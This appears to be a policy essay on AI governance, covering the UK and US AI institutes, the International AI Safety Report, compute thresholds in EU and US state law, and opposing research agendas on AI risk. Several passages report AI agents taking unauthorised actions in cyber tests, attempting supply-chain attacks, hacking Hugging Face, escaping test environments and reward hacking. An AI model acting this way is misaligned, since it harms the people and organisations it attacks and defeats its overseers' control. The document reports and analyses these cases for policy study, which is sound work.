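- **Dual-use capabilities:** could a model help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a weapon?
- **Societal impacts:** does it produce biased output, invade privacy, manipulate people or weaken trust in institutions?
- **System safety and security:** how easily can someone get round its safeguards?
- **Loss of control:** can it deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene?

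The government expected existing harms to increase as AI spread through society, so it wanted to test societal impacts both before and after a model's release. But one of its arguments for having an institute was a stronger reason to test the other subjects. It said that only a government can run tests that require secret knowledge about national security. Universities and charities can test a chatbot for racial bias, but they can't easily get classified information about building a weapon.

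In 2024 the institute widened its scope again. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* explains that the institute had so far looked at how models themselves could cause harm, but that the risks to people also depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model. The same chatbot, for example, is more dangerous in a hospital that has no way to catch its errors.

### From safety to security

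On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced the Conservatives, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the Conservative government had founded, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks to security and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

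Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Kyle's claim is wrong about the institute's mandate, since one of its four original areas included biased output and discrimination. eWeek called the announcement a significant departure from that mandate. His claim is more accurate about the institute's actual work. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and how well safeguards worked. So ministers were mostly abandoning a plan to study bias, because the institute did not have a large body of research on it.

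Ministers gave national security, public confidence and economic growth as their reasons. They gave no evidence that bias had become less serious or that the institute's tests for it had failed. The institute's earlier work also makes the mention of free speech hard to explain, since the subject was not among its original test areas. Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European governments over free speech on the same day. The timing suggests that ministers had American politics in mind but doesn't prove it.

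Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was deeply concerned about the government agency dropping its focus on bias (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) based its objection on national security, the government's own concern. It argued that using frontier models in defence work creates national security risks because the models have security flaws.

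### What the institute studies and funds now

The AI Security Institute dropped bias from its scope but kept several other social questions. Its *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, gives three tests that guide the choice of subjects: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions. Six areas met these tests: cyber misuse, dangerous science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience.

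Societal resilience was new that year. It includes overreliance on AI, unreliable output that endangers people's health, and disruption to the labour market. The institute wanted to focus on situations where people encounter AI that they cannot control or consent to, a concern it shares with AI Now. An algorithm that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits could easily fit this description. Bias would be less likely to pass the second test, since a crude old formula can discriminate as badly as a frontier model.

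In practice, security dominates. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists about 40 posts between February and late October 2026. Roughly ten are mainly about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks or defend against them, and about as many concern models that cheat, escape their test environments or act against instructions, or how to oversee such models. Two deal with human influence: one on whether chatbots admit to being AI, the other on flattery. One measures how much AI raises productivity at work. No title mentions bias or discrimination. (The institute keeps some of its research secret for security reasons, so the full programme may lean further towards security than the blog does.)

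There is clear evidence to justify the attention to models that disobey. In 2023 the government wrote that there "may be a risk" of people losing control. In 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often in simulations than the company's earlier models. Any institute with a mission to prevent surprises, whatever its name, would have had to study this behaviour.

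The AI Security Institute's grants suggest a slightly different scope from its blog. Its *Strengthening AI resilience*, from April 2025, announces 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. They include training union members about AI's risks, studying how local authorities adopt AI, stopping models from using a photograph to work out where someone is, and examining the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. The institute awarded these grants two months after it dropped bias from its remit, but it had designed the programme the year before. Its *Grants* page describes a later scheme, the Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and other misuse.

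The largest sum goes to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's Alignment Project had over £27 million by February 2026 and had made its first 60 grants. The 20 earlier projects could receive at most £200,000 each, or £4 million altogether. The difference doesn't exactly measure the government's priorities, because OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the larger fund, and Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also support it. Companies have more commercial reasons to pay for research that makes their models obey instructions than to pay for union training.

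In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives responsibility for online safety and misinformation to the department for culture and media. Different departments now handle the subjects that officials separated for a two-day meeting in 2023.

Research on frontier AI also depends on the companies that build it for access to their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October ministers said the institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers who study automated benefit decisions may also struggle to get access, but a British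 court or parliament can order a British agency to disclose its files.

### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain. In a note to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the two institutes would work together on safety standards and tests for advanced models. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

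The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instructs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess rival countries' AI and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. Lutnick gave an openly political explanation, complaining that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and cited no finding about the risks. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) likewise saw the new name as a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness.

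The word "demonstrable" seems to require evidence, which could be useful, but it is unclear what counts as a demonstration. Nobody had used AI to cause a biological catastrophe, so the evidence for that risk came from tests and expert judgement, as did the evidence for loss of control. Lutnick's statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI only as a possible flaw in adversaries' systems, although much of the best evidence of AI agents disobeying instructions in 2026 came from American models.

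As in Britain, the centre's daily work seems to have changed less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. It had less influence than its British counterpart, which had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

A year later, in June 2026, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. Security officials had good grounds for concern, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, but some of their colleagues thought they were also trying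 to take over work the centre already did. When the centre stopped publishing, outside researchers lost a public source of information about the most capable models.

### The International AI Safety Report narrows

The third product of Bletchley was a "State of the Science" report, which the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead. It was to summarise existing research without recommending policies. That November, the government told Parliament that the report would cover frontier AI. The interim version of May 2024 had "advanced AI" in its title. The first full edition, in January 2025, dropped the phrase and was called the International AI Safety Report.

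Both full editions are about general-purpose AI, which the writers chose because it had advanced especially fast. They therefore cover a chatbot that an employer uses to rank job applicants, but not software that only ranks applicants. The editions differ in the risks they examine.

| Kind of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same subjects, with more on crime |
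| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The 2026 report no longer has separate sections on bias, the research gap, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. It added a section on human autonomy, which includes the concern that people who rely on AI may think less critically or become attached to chatbots.

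Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for narrowing the report to emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They thought a careful review was especially valuable there because so much was uncertain, and they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations panel. Neither reason implies that the omitted harms had diminished. Focusing on uncertain risks is a sensible way to use 100 experts' time, but the long-term effect of market concentration is also very uncertain.

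The change also affects how governments can use the report. When Kyle defended the institute's new name in February 2025, he cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger might come from models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. That edition also had a section on bias, which he had just told the institute not to focus on. A minister who made the same choice after February 2026 could cite the report without ignoring a section on bias.

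### Wider agendas in Paris, New Delhi and New York

The summits widened their scope while the report and the institutes narrowed theirs. France's AI Action Summit, in February 2025, had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was now part of the trust theme. At India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, one of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. Others dealt with skills, social inclusion and access to the resources that AI requires.

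These agendas included much of what the civil society groups had asked for in 2023, but they were wide enough to include industry's priorities too. President Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Economic opportunity competed with both present and future risks for attention.

The hosts mainly chose the subjects, and not all other governments accepted their choice. Around 60 countries and organisations backed the Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not sign. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit closed.

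The United Nations took the broadest approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they are to summarise the research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policies. Their mandate sets no minimum level of capability, so it covers both algorithms that decide on welfare payments and a possible superintelligence. Its main limit is that it covers only civilian uses, so the panel can't take up autonomous weapons, a subject on which the advanced-AI and current-AI camps could agree.

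The panel could restore the subjects that Bengio and colleagues left out, but they published their narrower report before it had produced anything.

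## Computing thresholds as a legal line around advanced AI

An expert panel can change its subject every year, but companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. The phrase "advanced AI" makes this no clearer than "transformative AI" does. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* mentions a suggestion that developers should ideally know whether a definition covers a model before they build it.

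Lawmakers in Europe and the United States chose training compute as the measure because developers can estimate it before they start. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens in the training text (words or parts of words), then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model falls under its strictest rules for general-purpose AI, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

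### Three ways to define a frontier model

Lawmakers can define a frontier model by the compute used to train it, by how it compares with the best existing models, or by the dangerous things it can do.

A compute threshold covers every sufficiently large model, including those with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for and those that turn out to be mediocre. It misses small specialised models, such as tools for designing proteins, and models that achieve a lot with little compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, partly accounted for specialised models. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how developers had to report most models above 10^26 operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

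A definition based on comparison with the best existing models, like the one Britain used for the Bletchley summit, keeps up with the technology without amendments to the law. It also picks out the models most likely to do something new. But a model no longer meets the definition once enough better ones exist, even if it can still help someone make a weapon. Developers would also find it hard to know whether the law covered their models, since they can't see their rivals' unreleased models, and a rival's launch could suddenly change their legal duties.

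A capability test checks directly for the abilities people fear, whatever the size of the model. Companies already run such tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes one in which novices carry out a simulated sequence of the core steps in a biological attack. Only some of them have a model's help, and the testers measure how much that help raises the success rate. But a developer has to build the model before testing it, and can test only for dangers somebody has imagined. Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

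Compute is probably the poorest guide to danger of the three, but it is the only one a developer can know before training begins.

### The rules in force

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, with different numbers and different duties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
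| What counts | Pretraining, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning | Original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Broadly as in California |
| Who is covered | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Developers of such models, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
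| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

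The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its 10^25 line poses systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely through the European market. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also give a model below the line the same designation if other evidence, such as the model's abilities or number of users, suggests a similar risk.

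In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission added a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to indicate which models are general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech doesn't count, because it does just one job. Developers of general-purpose models between 10^23 and 10^25 have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

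The California Legislature's *SB 53* depends more on the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in danger. Only companies above the revenue line must have a safety framework. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This requirement matters for models that a laboratory uses only to build the next model, which could escape the EU's duties because those apply mainly to models on the market.

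New York's legislature originally based its test on a company's computing costs rather than its revenue. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, but some differences remain. For example, New York offers employees no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

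These state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks that Congress is increasingly unlikely to do so and that a legal challenge is the bigger risk.

These laws use other thresholds besides compute. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. So an incident can involve the kind of behaviour that worried lawmakers and still fall outside the law because it did too little damage.

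### How quickly a capability falls below the line

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and less than 10^25 after a little over 15 months.

| Months from now | Operations needed | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
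|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Just at it | Yes |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 18 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The result changes little with the estimate. The capability would fall below 10^25 operations in about 17 months with a fivefold improvement each year, and in about 20 with a fourfold improvement. A capability that starts at 10^27 operations would take the same 15 months to fall below California's line.

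This calculation shows how soon somebody could build such a model below the line, but it may happen later or not at all. A leading laboratory with better algorithms might use the same amount of compute as before to get a stronger model. The best models would then stay above the line, while smaller developers below it could match the previous year's best.

In 2026, some of the best models already fell below the computing threshold. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

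### Who escapes, and from what

It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic has slipped out of California's law, but the figure doesn't show that.

Anthropic's method of counting operations seems to match California's fairly well. backslashN (2026) reports in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that an Anthropic executive clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. If so, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53. Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires for a new frontier model, or tell the state about a critical incident involving that Claude model. It might do both anyway, since it published safety documents before the law existed.

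Anthropic is probably still covered. "Most" implies that at least one of its models used more than 10^26 operations, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million. A commenter on the same post guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold, though outsiders can't confirm this. A rival that kept every model just below 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the California law, however capable those models were.

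The EU still presumes that a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations poses systemic risk. Its count of a model's training compute may also be higher than Anthropic's, because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a small model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate the training text with a larger model, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the EU's threshold, although the first figure alone does not. Kaplan's figure is only an upper bound, so it can't be used to determine which Claude models, if any, fall below that threshold.

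The poster backslashN was more worried about international agreements than about California. Many proposals to slow AI development rely on inspectors who watch large computing clusters. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations but only 48 days to perform 1.7 × 10^25. After a year of sixfold progress, a developer could finish the same job in the original time with a sixth of the chips, and inspectors would have many more small clusters to find.

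### Governance misspecification

A compute line is prone to governance misspecification, the mismatch between a rule's terms and its purpose that Maas warned about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes the term from AI safety research, where reward hacking poses the same problem. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a good proxy for racing well, instead of for winning. It learned to score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

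A legal rule is overinclusive if it covers things lawmakers had no reason to regulate, and underinclusive if it misses things they wanted to cover. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive because its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and legislators had to replace it. A 1992 American law on digital music recording was underinclusive. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape and excluded computer hard drives, so the law did not apply to MP3 players when they arrived.

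The closest precedent for AI thresholds is the American limit on exports of high-performance computers. The government wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991, it defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. But ordinary computers improved quickly, and foreign companies could sell machines that American companies could not. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

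Raising the number could not solve the problem for long. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, without any single machine exceeding the limit. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, for nearly seven years the number had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls.

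A training threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold, including some with models far from the frontier. As algorithms improve, developers can build more dangerous models below it. Critics already complain about both problems. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that set its threshold at 10^25. He said that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Seven weeks later, Kaplan's disclosure suggested that some frontier models fell below a threshold of 10^26.

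Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on the risk they want to address. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall roughly sixfold a year, because the ability stays dangerous as the computing needed to produce it falls. If they are worried about surprises from the newest models, the threshold should follow the frontier, which may mean raising it. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. Dafoe's definition of advanced AI had the same ambiguity, because its meaning depended on whether the base year moved.

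### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is crude in the same way. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but the limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

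The argument is stronger for laws that mainly require developers to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI's risks, so that governments don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. If the law covers a harmless model, its developer wastes some time on paperwork, which does much less harm than a mistaken ban would.

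However, wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, because a regulator can review and exempt a model above the line but nobody is obliged to review one below it. A first filter should therefore be low, and the duties it triggers should be light. The EU's rules meet this standard better than California's in one respect, since the Commission can add models from below the line and developers can argue that theirs should be exempt. California's rules allow neither, although the duties they impose are lighter overall.

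Governor Newsom cited this weakness in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because its focus on large and expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that legislators may then need to act again.

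### Keeping the line up to date

One remedy is to let officials change the definition quickly. American export rules for AI chips show that this can work. After the first rule in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions of its chips that it could still sell to China. A year later the Commerce Department issued a new rule to cover them, and it took effect in less than a week.

California considered giving its officials a similar power and decided against it. According to an early analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced. To address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute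 threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The state's technology department will instead review the definitions annually, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes that only the legislature can make. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states.

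A law can also combine several tests, so that a developer who falls below one threshold may still exceed another. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists company value, capital raised, spending on AI research, staff numbers and a compute threshold that a commission could adjust. It also requires the company's systems to meet a standard of capability. This combination would be harder to evade than a single number, but companies would also find it harder to tell whether the law covers them.

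A legal threshold could also measure something closer to capability than compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This would close one loophole in compute thresholds, because a developer that reached a low loss with an unusually efficient algorithm would still hit the limit.

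Kaplan replied that it would leave a different loophole. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve scientific problems or act as an agent, and this can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

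| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can lead to reward hacking, as in the boat race. Kaplan preferred a mixture of measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside laboratories, and a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic would benefit commercially from avoiding a limit on pretraining, but the figures for OpenAI's models still support the objection.

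In November 2026 California officials proposed a broader set of rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Officials also want to be able to limit the use of AI to develop its own successors. According to Wiblin, the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. The cap would apply to a dangerous activity instead of the size of a finished model, but inspectors would have to distinguish that activity from everything else running in a data centre. None of these proposals is law yet.

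### Ball's case for governing only the frontier

Some researchers would not base regulation on categories of models at all. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target uses and their impact instead. Such rules would cover a crude hiring tool as easily as a frontier model.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees about what is practical. Ball, an American policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, does not oppose rules about uses, but thinks they can easily become onerous and are not enough to deal with frontier AI. Ball argues that a regime for all AI is unlikely to be possible at present, because AI has too many uses and its capabilities spread too quickly to small developers whom the state can hardly monitor, and considers governing frontier AI "more achievable".

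Ball gives several reasons for starting there. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a government can keep track of them without hiring thousands of new officials. The rest of the industry tends to copy the leaders' practices. New and dangerous capabilities are also likely to appear at the frontier first, when society is least prepared, so watching it shows governments what many more people will soon be able to do.

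But Ball also thinks thresholds for models are a poor way to find the frontier. Developers change their models almost every week, and may eventually build ones that never stop learning, so a regulator may not know which version to measure. Several thresholds also predate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, and would have missed some of those models even though they were clearly at the frontier. Ball would regulate companies instead, including all their models, internal uses and security practices. Such a rule would cover Anthropic even if every Claude model stayed below 10^26 operations.

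The rule would still need a way to identify a frontier company. Revenue and research spending are easier to measure than danger, but they are also only proxies for it, and a small laboratory with an unusually good algorithm could fall below the thresholds for both. Those thresholds would probably become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models.

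Ball's own plan is voluntary. Private bodies, licensed and supervised by government, would certify companies that met a higher standard of care. Those companies would then be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball is mainly concerned with physical harm and loss of property, though legislators could add algorithmic bias. The basic version, however achievable, would do nothing for someone wrongly denied benefits by an old formula. Courts and agencies can already apply older laws to such cases without first creating a regime for all AI.

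The plan's usefulness also depends on how long the preview lasts. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year and, with computing also getting cheaper, expects any costly capability to become ten times cheaper within about 12 months. Governments that regulate only the frontier would therefore have perhaps a year or two to prepare before developers not covered by the rules could offer the same capability.

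## Two research programmes of 2025 with opposite forecasts

In the spring of 2025, two pairs of researchers published opposite forecasts about AI a few weeks apart. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI that could wipe out humanity to arrive within years or decades, and want governments to be able to stop its development worldwide. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and want governments to invest in society's ability to withstand harm.

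### From superintelligence to an off switch

Barnett and Scher wrote for MIRI's technical governance team, not for the whole institute. They predict that AI will far surpass human experts in many fields, and that competition will push companies to deploy systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They think researchers understand almost nothing about what goals such systems develop and may need decades to learn how to shape them, while AI could go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than ten years. If all of this is right, superintelligence will arrive before anyone can control it. They regard loss of control, probably followed by extinction, as the default outcome.

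The agenda lists the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute in an appendix. The assumption that AI's goals are hard to control is especially important, because a long halt would be much harder to justify if controlling them turned out to be easy. The agenda mostly refers readers to earlier work for the argument that it is hard, so it is unlikely to persuade a sceptic on its own.

Barnett and Scher then describe four ways the world might respond, and rate how much each would expose people to four kinds of catastrophe.

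| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project:** the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light touch:** companies carry on with little intervention, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
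| **Threat of sabotage:** rival countries hold back by threatening each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and they follow mainly from how Barnett and Scher describe each response. The halt rates well partly because they describe a halt that works. If one country secretly kept going, the risk of losing control might be as high as in an open race. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but it doesn't seem to affect the ratings.

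They accept there was not enough political support for a halt in 2025, so they mainly ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop dangerous AI work if they later decided to. Like Dafoe in 2018, they think people have to prepare before the danger is obvious. They point to the treaty against biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they admit neither is a close precedent, because AI development will probably bring large economic and military benefits until it has to stop.

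Much of the research they propose responds to a timing problem. Suppose governments agree to a ten-year halt so that researchers can learn to control AI. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that takes 10^26 operations at the start of the halt would take about 1.7 × 10^18 at the end. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could complete that run in a little over an hour.

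Progress would surely slow if the big laboratories stopped. Barnett and Scher suggest that new ideas may get harder to find, and that rogue developers would have little hardware for experiments. But even if the computing needed fell by only half each year, a hundred of these chips could finish the same job in four weeks.

One of Barnett and Scher's highest-priority questions is therefore which computers governments would have to monitor during a halt, and how that would change over time. Another is what else governments could control. They might keep new algorithms secret, or offer AI researchers reasons to work on something safer, as they did with some former Soviet nuclear scientists. The forecast that AI's abilities will grow faster than anyone's control over them thus leads Barnett and Scher to consider inspections of data centres, and perhaps limits on research itself. They recognise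 that a dictator could use such powers, and they ask how inspectors could check a computer's work without reading everything on it.

The agenda has about 400 questions. A lawyer could start now on whether an American president has the legal power to halt AI development, but questions about how to respond when a country breaks an agreement are probably better left to officials with access to secret information. Barnett and Scher also ask how long North Korea would need to make an advanced AI chip, how to shut down an AI that has copied itself out of its laboratory, and what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. They mark one task, working out what is morally good for the universe, as too vague to start on.

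### From slow adoption to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed: the invention of AI methods such as large language models, the development of products that use them, and the decisions of people and organisations to adopt those products.

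A laboratory might train a model that reads X-rays better than any doctor, but another company would still have to build a tool that works with hospital records and satisfies regulators. Hospitals would then have to buy it, train their staff and decide who is responsible when the tool is wrong. A better model does little to speed up these later steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's biggest economic and social effects to take decades. In slides about their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that for workers, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

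The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, rejects both halves of this argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. A system that could learn any job as well as the best people would need much less help to fit into a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will build such a system soon.

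They also think people can control AI without first solving the problem of its goals, and they expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work. In a summary that shares the essay's title, Velikov lists some of the methods they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs. For example, an AI that drafts letters for a benefits office should not be able to stop anyone's payments. This protects claimants whether the AI has bad goals, has misread an instruction or is wrong.

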